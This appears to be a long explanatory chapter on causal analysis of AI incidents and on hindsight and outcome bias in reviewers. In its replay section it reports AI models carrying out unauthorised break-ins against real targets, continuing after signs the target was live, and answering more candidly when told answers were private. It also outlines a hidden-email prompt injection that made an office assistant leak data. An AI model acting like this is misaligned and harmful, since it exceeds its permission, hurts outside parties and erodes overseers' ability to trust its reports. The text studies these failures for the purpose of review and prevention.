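Engineers have many methods for analysing causes. Applied to the heater accident, three of the best known lead to different recommendations.

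The *five whys* method comes from Toyota's factories. Reviewers ask why the failure happened, then ask why about each answer, until they reach a cause the organisation can change.

1. Why was the customer poisoned? She ran a patio heater indoors because the chatbot had told her she could.
2. Why did the chatbot tell her that? The manual text it received contained no warning.
3. Why was there no warning? The contractor's software could not read the scanned page.
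4. Why did nobody notice? Nobody compared the converted text with the original.
5. Why not? The contract did not ask for a check.

The shop would now add a check to the contract, which is sensible. The exercise takes an hour and needs no training. But it follows a single chain of answers, and the second answer could equally have been that the shop told the chatbot always to offer a solution. That would have led the reviewers to the marketing department, and they would never have read the manual. Neither chain leads to the unanswered email. The method also has no step for checking whether an answer is true, and the second answer is an untested claim about a language model.

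A *fault tree* can show several causal chains at once. Engineers at Bell Labs developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, and Simon Mylius applied it to AI incidents in 2024. The analyst puts the failure at the top and works down through the events that could have produced it, joining them with AND gates where all the events must occur and OR gates where any one is enough.

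Suppose the reviewers decide that four events matter. H is the lack of a rule passing gas questions to a person, I is the model ignoring a warning it has received, W is the warning missing from the text, and S is the instruction always to offer a solution. They might draw a tree that amounts to this:

dangerous advice = H AND (I OR (W AND S))

They can read the "minimal cut sets" from the formula. These are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the failure. The two here are H with I, and H with W and S. H appears in both, so a rule passing gas questions to a person would have blocked every route on the tree. The five whys analysis did not identify that remedy. Engineers in a factory can also calculate how often the whole system will fail from the failure rates of its parts, but a shop is unlikely to know how often a model ignores a warning.

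The fault tree lists events without explaining why people allowed them, so it still leaves out the unanswered email. It contains only the branches somebody thought to draw, and a neat diagram can look complete when it isn't. Its logic gates are also too rigid for a language model, because an instruction in a prompt usually changes how likely an answer is but seldom guarantees it.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, designed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) for accidents in which every part may have worked as intended. In her theory, safety depends on control. Managers, operators and machines direct whatever is below them and get information back, and an accident means that this control was inadequate. Reviewers assemble the facts, draw the control structure, examine each person's or component's role, look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, and recommend changes. They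 ask what each person was responsible for, what they believed, and why their decisions made sense to them.

At the heater shop, the contractor believed that staff would use the text only to search for part numbers. The product manager believed that the developer's safety testing covered advice about heaters, but the developer's terms made customers responsible for testing their own products. The employee who was worried about safety questions could send the concern only to the manager's inbox. Together, these conditions left nobody in charge of dangerous questions, even though no single part had broken. The shop should therefore give somebody that job, with the power to delay a launch.

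I think this is the most important of the three findings, but it also takes the most work to reach, because it requires interviews at three companies, two of which may refuse. CAST doesn't rank the causes it finds or estimate how likely they were to produce the accident, so a long list of recommendations may leave the shop unsure where to begin. It also can't explain why the model came up with the open window. For a wrong delivery date, the five whys would be enough. When someone has gone to hospital, reviewers should at least draw the tree and interview the people involved.

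### A framework for AI agents

These methods are older than language models. Ezell and colleagues drew on the same tradition for a framework that covers AI agents, which use tools such as browsers and bank accounts. The framework sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are the training data and human feedback, the training method, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors vary with the job. The task may be vague, a tool may be broken or have too many permissions, or a web page may contain false information or hidden instructions from an attacker. Cognitive errors are the flaws that lead most directly to the harm. An agent may overlook something (observation), misread its significance (understanding), choose a bad course (decision-making) or carry out a good one badly (action execution).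 The paper uses "cognitive" only to group visible mistakes and doesn't claim that agents think as people do.

In the heater case, investigators can use the logs to choose the right label. If the text the chatbot received included the warning, the model made an error of observation or understanding. If the warning was missing, the immediate cause was poor information, which is a contextual factor, and the shop's instruction is a system factor that may have made things worse. The label matters because it affects who can fix the problem, since the developer can retrain the model and the shop can correct the manual.

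Without logs, the framework produces only a list of possible causes, as the paper's case study shows. In 2025, security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could use public information to suggest a cause in each category, but they couldn't tell whether the assistant had failed to recognise the hidden commands as untrustworthy or had recognised this and obeyed them anyway, two errors that need different fixes. They suggest checking the model's written reasoning to find out, but caution that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

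### Running the model again

Reviewers of an AI system can sometimes rerun a failure with one thing changed, which air accident investigators can't do with a wrecked aircraft. They take the transcript up to a point just before the failure, make the change, and have the model continue from there many times. Then they compare the results with repeated runs from the unedited transcript.

Suppose the heater reviewers run the customer's question 10,000 times under each of three conditions. Under the January conditions, they get 20 dangerous answers. With the warning page restored, they get none. With the page still missing but the instruction to offer a solution removed, they get two. The missing page mattered more than the instruction. The instruction made a dangerous answer about ten times more likely but wasn't necessary for one, so the fault tree was wrong to join it to the missing page with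 an AND gate.

Anthropic used such tests to check its first explanation of the break-ins, that the models had believed they were in a simulation. If that were right, evidence against the simulation should have reduced the attacks. At one decisive point in the transcript of Claude Mythos 5, the researchers added signs that the target was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same share as before. It gave up its original route completely only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. The model's statements about a simulation were therefore a poor explanation of its behavior.

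The same test produced a different result for an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had realised that its target was a real company. In replays of the unedited transcript, it interacted with the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record proving that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were harmless reading. A direct message from the operator cut it to zero. This model's mistake was apparently about permission. A developer who treated both cases as confusion about simulations would not have fixed either problem properly.

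Replays also show how much the original outcome depended on luck. An unreleased research model had stopped on its own after it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic gave this as one reason for "cautious optimism". When Anthropic later replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

This kind of test can fail in several ways. Most obviously, the model may be gone or inaccessible, like the one at the centre of METR's investigation at OpenAI. Ezell and colleagues say that a faithful reconstruction needs the same model version and software environment, and they recommend recording the random seed, the number from which the software generates its "random" choices. Even these may not be enough to reproduce a fault. One that Anthropic traced in 2025 came and went depending on which other operations ran before or after it, and on whether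 the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

Randomness is a problem even when reviewers have the right model. If they restore the warning page and see no dangerous answers in 100 attempts, they have learned almost nothing, because they would probably have seen none without the page either. They need enough repeats with and without the page to compare how often dangerous answers occur.

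The edits can also distort the result. Anthropic could not recreate its test environments perfectly, so another Claude model made up some of the tool responses. The earlier part of each transcript already contained bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. The position of an edit mattered too. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Because AI systems did much of the grading, Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

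Reviewers can instead rebuild the whole situation in a sealed environment and rerun it from the beginning. When Anthropic did this, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave on the real internet.

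Anthropic also asked the model for explanations by pausing transcripts and inserting questions, but the answers changed with the wording. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when told that the answer would stay private. Replays cannot establish how a model acquired a habit. Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of Mythos 5's slanted reasoning and found no single root cause.

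### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Sometimes the model is fine but the systems around it are broken. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one such failure, which users noticed weeks before the company understood it. The table uses the postmortem's dates and figures.

| Fault | Began | Claude models affected | Share of requests | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | 4 September |
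| A server setting put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not stated | 2 September |
| A compiler, which translates code for the chips, had a bug that could discard the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not stated | 4 September |

The postmortem gives two dates for the third fault. A reviewer would want to settle which is right, because the second and third faults began close together.

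The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests, yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. People who send many messages have more chances of having one misrouted, so a figure for requests alone would not have shown how many users were affected. Some users were affected much more than others because the system tended to send their follow-up messages to the same wrong server. The postmortem gives no shares for the other two faults, so readers can't work out how many requests were affected by at least one of the three.

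Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, and a test that scores only the final answer can miss such mistakes. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations that users had not reported, so they often lacked the examples needed to reproduce the faults.

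The overlap made diagnosis harder. The faults had different symptoms, at different rates, on different kinds of hardware, and together they looked like random decline. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change because it seemed ordinary. A forward timeline that included every deployment, even routine ones, would have shown the change alongside the jump in complaints. It would not have proved that one caused the other, since two other changes had gone live only days before.

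The compiler fault shows the risk of stopping at the first plausible cause. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding by accident. A team using the five whys in early August would probably have stopped one answer too soon. Anthropic never reproduced this bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway as a sensible precaution, so the cause remains unproven for that model.

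Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would continuously run quality checks on the systems customers use.

### The same pattern in 2026

Seven months later, in April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traces complaints about a decline in quality to three overlapping changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its work. On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its messages short, which made its code worse. By 20 April, it had reversed or repaired all three changes.

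Only the second was an ordinary bug. The first was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic later judged to be wrong, so a reviewer who searched only for broken code would have missed it. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and finding it took more than a week. One experiment, a change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the builds meant for outside users.

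Anthropic identified the third cause by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a wider set of evaluations after each removal. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop in performance. The evaluations it had run for several weeks before the release had shown no problem.

Anthropic's evaluations had therefore missed a decline that users could see, as in 2025. This doesn't prove that the earlier remedies failed, because the 2025 faults were in the servers and the 2026 changes were in the products built on top of them. Anthropic says it could immediately rule out the servers. It has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly and to have more employees use the public version. The update doesn't give the share of users or requests affected, so outsiders can't compare the damage with the damage in 2025.

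## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

When the manager approved the launch on 1 November, nobody at the heater shop knew that a customer would end up in hospital. Reviewers do know, but they still have to judge how dangerous the chatbot looked that day and whether the manager decided well. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that knowing the outcome distorts both judgements, and that people mostly don't notice.

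### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias makes a known outcome look more foreseeable than it was. In *Hindsight Bias*, a review of a literature that then had more than 800 papers, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into three components.

The simplest form of hindsight bias is distorted memory. Suppose the product manager told a colleague in October that the chatbot would be fine, but in February he remembers having been uneasy about it. Anyone with a record of the October conversation can catch this mistake. Another form is inevitability, the belief that things could not have turned out differently. A third is foreseeability, the belief that one knew what would happen. In a reviewer, this becomes the thought "I would have seen this coming", which easily leads to the conclusion that the people involved should have seen it too.

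Roese and Vohs trace these components to partly different causes. Memory shifts because people fit new facts into what they already know, and facts that agree with the outcome become easier to recall. The sense of inevitability comes mainly from explaining the event, and better explanations make it stronger. The sense of foreseeability depends more on self-esteem, the wish for a predictable world, and how easily the outcome now makes sense. They admit that the evidence for separating the three is still sparse. The effect of explanation should still concern anyone who has just finished a causal analysis, because a good fault tree can make the accident seem inevitable.

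Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. It can occur without hindsight bias. Suppose the shop's tests before launch had found one dangerous answer in 5,000 gas questions, and a reviewer accepts that figure. She calls the launch reckless because a woman was poisoned, although she would have approved the same file if nobody had been hurt. She hasn't changed her view of the odds, so her mistake is outcome bias alone. If a colleague insisted that the risk must have looked more like one in 50, he would be showing hindsight bias, whatever he thought of the decision. Showing him the test results might correct his estimate, but it wouldn't change her judgement, because she already accepts them.

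Experienced people sometimes resist the idea of hindsight bias because they think only a fool would learn nothing from an accident. Roese and Vohs answer that whether people should use the new knowledge depends on the purpose. The shop should treat gas questions as dangerous from now on, but that doesn't mean the manager had the same reason to do so in November.

### What people think they would have known

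*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that founded this field, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, the students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage gave each side some advantages. One group then estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence, which said that one of the outcomes had really happened. Each of these four groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four were false.

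| Outcome of the war | Average estimate with no ending given | Average estimate after reading that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, but students who read a false ending also rated that ending as more likely. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than students who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Measured in odds, the effect was larger for outcomes that had looked unlikely beforehand, as serious accidents usually do.

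These results may reflect reasonable learning rather than bias. A student who reads that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare, and may be right to raise her estimate of how likely they were to win. Fischhoff conceded that he couldn't rule this out from the first experiment, because nobody knows the correct probability of each outcome in a war that happened once.

His second experiment largely deals with the objection. He gave 80 other students the same passages and endings but asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The average estimate of students who really didn't know is close to a right answer, and the new students overshot it by 9.2 points. Trying to ignore the ending barely helped, since the difference between 9.2 and 10.8 was not statistically significant.

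In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Students who knew the ending guessed that the others had given the reported outcome a probability 8.7 points higher than students who did not know it guessed. Of the three experiments, this is the closest to a reviewer's job, which is to work out how a situation looked to other people before anything had gone wrong.

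The ending also changed which facts students considered relevant. One sentence in the war passage said that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read no ending rated this sentence 4.28 on average. The average was 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won and 5.78 among those who read that the British had won, presumably because the officers' caution explained the victory.

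In the heater case, the employee's email about safety questions similarly looks, after the accident, like the most important document in the launch file. On 10 October it may have been one of forty messages in the manager's inbox, several of them about worries that came to nothing. Reviewers who quote only that email give readers a much clearer warning than the manager had.

Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of what they predicted. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

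Knowing the outcome can also make people misremember the facts of a case. Roese and Vohs describe a study by Carli in which participants read an account of a romantic encounter, and some learned that it had ended in rape. A week later, that group misremembered details in ways that fitted the ending. Staff interviewed months after an incident may therefore sincerely describe warnings as clearer than they were.

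Hindsight bias can lead to bad advice as well as unfair blame. If reviewers decide that the manager overlooked an obvious danger, they will recommend a more careful manager. But if the danger was hard to see from his position, a new manager will be no safer, and the shop needs a better way to detect the danger. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the 1975 paper, describes the extreme case, in which the past seems to hold no surprises and people then meet many in the future.

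### How large the effect is, and whether it replicates

In two meta-analyses, knowing an outcome had a modest average effect on how likely people judged it to be. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham combined 122 studies in 1991 and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. In 2004, Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. At 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't, but many people in such experiments show no bias at all.

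Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. They also tested 608 people in a repeat of a related 1977 experiment and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

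The larger failed replication comes from Brazil. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, tested 431 people and found no significant difference between estimates made with and without knowledge of the outcome. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was only 0.12. The catalogue's other failed replication, by Pinto (2024), has such a similar title and finding that it may be an earlier report of the same work, so it would be unwise to count it separately.

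Given the number of other studies, hindsight bias fairly certainly exists, but these results leave its size uncertain. An effect of 0.60 would matter in almost any review, whereas one of 0.12 would be hard to notice. Seda and colleagues point out that the outcomes in Fischhoff's passages are emotionally neutral. Few readers care who won a distant war in Nepal, so results from these passages may not apply well to reviewers who have just spoken to a poisoned customer's husband.

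### The same decision with a different ending

Fischhoff measured estimates of probability. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether outcomes also affect people's opinion of a decision when the probabilities are given. They told participants everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities.

In one experiment, participants judged a physician's decision to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when they were told the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they were told the man died, although the physician had done nothing differently.

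The first experiment had only 20 participants, all students, and each saw both versions of every case. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so 46% of the paired ratings were identical. They rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of pairs and after a failure in 9%. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether they should have considered the outcome. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight also said they had not considered it, but all four had given higher average ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

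A later experiment used simple bets, which leave less room to suspect that the decision-maker had private information. A man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a developer that postpones a launch may get credit for caution if a rival's product fails and look timid if it doesn't.

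In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. This time each person saw only one ending, as a real reviewer does. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision himself.

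These effects are much larger than those in the hindsight experiments, though they come from a single scenario. The study had no group that rated the decision without an ending, so we can't tell how much the death lowered the rating and how much the success raised it. Even after the death, participants on average rated the decision slightly more right than wrong.

Most of the students who answered the question in the original 1988 study thought that outcomes should not count, but most people in the 2023 replication thought that they should, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale. Some may have taken the question to mean that a physician should consider possible outcomes before operating, which is obviously true. But if they meant that actual outcomes should count, reminding reviewers to disregard outcomes would not be enough, because many don't agree with that principle. The 44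 people who said outcomes should not count still rated the successful decision higher, by 0.64 standard deviations.

### Experts and jurors

Experts might do better than students and online volunteers because they have professional standards to apply. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested 112 practising anaesthesiologists. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, they did so because a large study of malpractice claims, begun in 1985, relied on independent reviewers to judge whether the care had been substandard.

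The researchers took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. Each reviewer then rated the care in a mixture of original and altered cases, without knowing the purpose of the study. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

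This experiment is the most relevant to incident review because its participants were doing something very close to the real job. It also bears on near misses. Suppose two customers get the same dangerous answer from the heater chatbot. One follows it and ends up in hospital, while the other decides it is too cold to fetch the heater. The shop made the same mistakes both times, but reviewers who behave like the anaesthesiologists will judge it much more leniently in the second case. They may then fail to learn from an incident in which nobody was hurt.

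Doctors don't always respond this way. In a survey of community physicians about malpractice cases, changing the patient's outcome hardly affected how many thought the patient should have seen a specialist, while changing the symptoms affected it a great deal. Asking what somebody should have done next, rather than asking doctors to judge the care, may reduce the outcome's influence, but the two studies differed in too many ways to be sure.

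The same difficulty arises in negligence law, where judgments are supposed to depend on whether conduct was reasonable at the time. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked participants whether a city should protect a riverside property owner against flood damage. One group considered the evidence at an imaginary administrative hearing before any flood, while two other groups considered parallel evidence at an imaginary trial after a flood.

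Three quarters of the group that judged without knowing the outcome concluded that a flood was too unlikely to justify hiring bridge tenders for the winter. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* reports that a majority of those who judged in hindsight found the decision not to hire them negligent. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24% supported hiring them when judging without knowledge of the flood, compared with 56.9% in hindsight. The second figure combines both trial groups, one of which had received instructions meant to counter the bias.

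A real weakness in the design is that the groups differed in setting as well as in their knowledge of the flood, since one took part in a hearing about future spending and the other in a trial about past conduct. Still, calling a city negligent should be harder than recommending that it take more care, so the change of setting should, if anything, have reduced the gap. Participants who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of its probability, which points to hindsight bias. Outcome bias may have contributed to the verdicts as well. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, a law article, warns that both biases make jurors harsher, hindsight bias by making the accident look predictable and outcome bias by making whoever caused it look careless.

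Real cases are harder to interpret than experiments. In 2012, an Italian court convicted a group of scientists and an official of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed about 300 people. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016), a review chapter on hindsight bias, treats the verdict as a likely example because the court held that the group should have known more than anyone could have known. But the prosecution also complained that the group had given residents false reassurance, and one can criticise that without expecting anyone to predict an earthquake. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014.

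### When a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision

Baron and Hershey do not recommend that reviewers avoid these distortions by ignoring the outcome. Participants in their experiments knew everything the decision-maker knew, so the outcome gave them no further information about the quality of the decision. Reviewers rarely know that much. If the shop has lost or is hiding its test results, an accident is a clue to what they showed. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a reason to mislead the people judging them.

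Hershey and Baron returned to the question in a 1992 paper, *Judgment by Outcomes*, which asks when it is justified to judge a decision by its outcome. The answer depends on how much else the reviewer knows. Suppose, for example, that 20% of AI launches are careless, and that careless launches fail 30% of the time and careful ones 5% of the time. A reviewer knows only that a launch has failed.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 launches are careless and 60 of those fail, while 40 of the 800 careful launches fail. Of the 100 failed launches, 60 were careless, so learning that a launch failed raises the chance that it was careless from 20% to 60%. The reviewer has good reason to suspect carelessness and should ask for the launch file.

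Now suppose she reads the file before considering the failure. It contains thorough tests, a prompt answer to every recorded concern, and a sensible argument for going ahead. Only 2% of launches with files like this are careless. If careless and careful launches fail at the same rates as before, the failure should change her mind much less.

| Per 1,000 launches | Reviewer knows nothing else | Reviewer has read a good launch file |
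|---|---|---|
| Careless launches | 200 | 20 |
| Careless launches that fail | 60 | 6 |
| Careful launches | 800 | 980 |
| Careful launches that fail | 40 | 49 |
| Chance that a failed launch was careless | 60% | 11% |

In both columns, the failure multiplies the odds of carelessness by six, because careless launches fail six times as often as careful ones. But with a good file those odds start very small, so they are still small after the failure. A reviewer who has read the good file and is still 60% sure of carelessness is giving the accident far too much weight.

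On the same figures, a success is only weak evidence that a launch was careful. Of the 200 careless launches, 140 don't fail, so a good outcome lowers the chance that a launch was careless only from 20% to about 16%. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. On these figures, an industry that reviews only its failures would never examine most of its careless launches.

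Repeated outcomes are more informative than single ones. If a developer is either always careless or always careful, two independent failures multiply the odds of carelessness by 36. That would raise a reviewer's estimate of the chance of carelessness from 20% to 90%, or from 2% to about 42%. One failure after a well-documented launch may be bad luck, but after a second, reviewers have good reason to ask whether the documents are as reliable as they had assumed.

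Hindsight bias can also distort the inputs to this calculation. After an accident, a reviewer may underestimate how often careful launches fail. If she puts their failure rate at 1% instead of 5%, her estimate of the chance of carelessness rises from 20% before the accident is counted to 88% afterwards. She can also count the accident twice, by reading the launch file more harshly because she knows what happened and then adding the accident as further evidence. Her starting estimate has to come from judging the file as if she didn't know the outcome, which Fischhoff's students found very hard to do.

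The figures also don't separate kinds of failure, though the kind matters in practice. If the heater shop tested its chatbot only on deliveries and refunds, dangerous advice about gas will lead reviewers to a gap in the tests that anyone can see in the file. They can then criticise that gap without using the accident as evidence.

*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that outcomes can be legitimate evidence about the quality of a decision, but that judges admit or exclude them haphazardly and treat them differently in different areas of law.

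### Reviewing AI incidents

These experiments used wars, therapy cases, operations, bets and floods. Participants usually had a page or less to read and nobody to question, whereas a team reviewing an AI incident may have weeks, thousands of transcripts and access to staff. Being able to look up what people wrote at the time could reduce the distortion, but weeks of explaining an event could also increase it, because they produce a very coherent story. The anaesthesia and flood studies didn't test people reviewing AI incidents, so their percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for those reviewers.

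Knowing the outcome probably distorts reviews of AI deployments more than it distorted judgements in Baron and Hershey's study. Their participants knew that 8% of patients die from the operation, but the people who launch an AI system seldom have such a figure, so a reviewer has to estimate what risk they should have expected. Hindsight bias can inflate that estimate, and outcome bias can make the verdict harsher still.

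Bias may also affect the language models that did much of the transcript reading in METR's and Anthropic's 2026 investigations. Models learn from human writing, including a great deal by people who were sure, after an event, that they had seen it coming. Reviewers therefore can't safely assume that models are neutral, or that they share human biases to the same degree. METR's AI analysts tended to side with the agents they read about, so they might be too lenient.

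A review team can cheaply test its own model for hindsight bias and outcome bias. It could take one launch file and write three versions of the cover note, one reporting that a customer went to hospital, one reporting a year without incident, and one giving no outcome. The model would read each version a few hundred times, always in a fresh session, because a model that sees two versions together may keep its answers consistent, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did. Each time, it would estimate how likely a serious failure had looked at launch and rate the decision to go ahead. If its estimates are higher when the note mentions the hospital, it is showing hindsight bias. To isolate outcome bias, the team would add an agreed failure rate to the file and check whether the ratings still change with the outcome.

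The version without an outcome has to be worded like a routine check, because a request to "review this incident" reveals that something went wrong. A well-known case may also be in the model's training data. A model trained on accounts of the Hugging Face break-in can't assess the tests that led to it without hindsight, even if the cover note omits the outcome, so the team would have to use an obscure or invented case.

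## Procedures that limit hindsight bias

Reviewers can't forget an outcome on request, so the most promising remedies rely on what people wrote before the failure, or on readers who have never heard of it. Some of this work has to happen before launch, when nobody knows whether there will be a review.

### Predictions written before launch

The simplest precaution is to write down what might go wrong and how likely it seems. In *Hindsight*, an early report on his experiments, Fischhoff (1974) advised people who wanted to forecast better to record their predictions and their reasons. For an AI launch, everyone with a say in the approval would separately list the serious failures they can imagine, estimate the probability of each over a fixed period, and give their reasons. Someone would then date the lists and put them in the launch file, where nobody can edit them.

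Suppose the product manager at the heater shop had estimated a 2% chance of dangerous advice about gas in the first year. Reviewers could still call that estimate careless, but they could no longer claim that he had expected the accident.

His memory would be a poor substitute for the list, even if it were mostly accurate. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, had volunteers answer general-knowledge questions and recall their answers shortly afterwards. Forty of them saw the correct answers in between. They recalled about 92% of their own answers correctly, but in 52 of their 79 mistakes they remembered being right when they had been wrong. Another 40 people, who never saw the correct answers, made that error in only 40 of their 86 mistakes.

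One accident can't show that a 2% risk estimate was too low, because events with a 2% chance do happen. A developer with many launches can check its predictions as a group. If it gave each of 40 launches a 5% chance of serious failure, it should expect about two failures. Eight failures would be very hard to explain as bad luck, unless the launches shared a fault.

Vague predictions such as "some answers may be inaccurate" are useless for this because they fit almost any failure. People may also give low risk estimates to get a launch approved, or high ones to protect themselves later. If the failure that happens isn't on anyone's list, reviewers learn that nobody had thought of it, but they still have to work out whether somebody should have.

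### The premortem

A *premortem* is a meeting meant to help a team list more of the ways its plan could fail. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method and described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, who later uses the full list to strengthen the plan.

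Pretending that a project has already failed makes it easier to voice doubts. In a premortem for software to plan military air campaigns, a man who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said the program would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster method but had been reluctant to mention it.

Klein cites a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in support of the premortem. He says it found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Collins, in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that the study found only that people gave about 30% more reasons, and that it did not assess whether those reasons were good.

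Later trials offer somewhat better support. Collins describes one by Veinott and colleagues (2010), in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found a drop in confidence among 53 students. In a second experiment, groups did no better than people working alone. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident.

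A 2016 trial by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, is more useful because it examined what the teams found. The researchers gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges scored the results blind and found that premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams were also better at spotting risks that people had missed in the real project on which the exercise was based.

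None of these trials tested whether a premortem protects a later review from hindsight bias, and running one could make the bias worse. A team that lists every reason for failure it can think of will list something that matches almost any accident. The match shows only that someone could imagine the harm when told to. To learn how seriously the team took the risk, reviewers need to know what probability people gave it and what the manager did next.

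Some teams keep no record of their premortems. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in the US government, warn that news of one may leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for a plan, so they held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and wrote nothing down. This probably makes people more candid, but it leaves a reviewer without a record. An AI developer could compromise by recording the risks, probabilities and responses but not who raised them.

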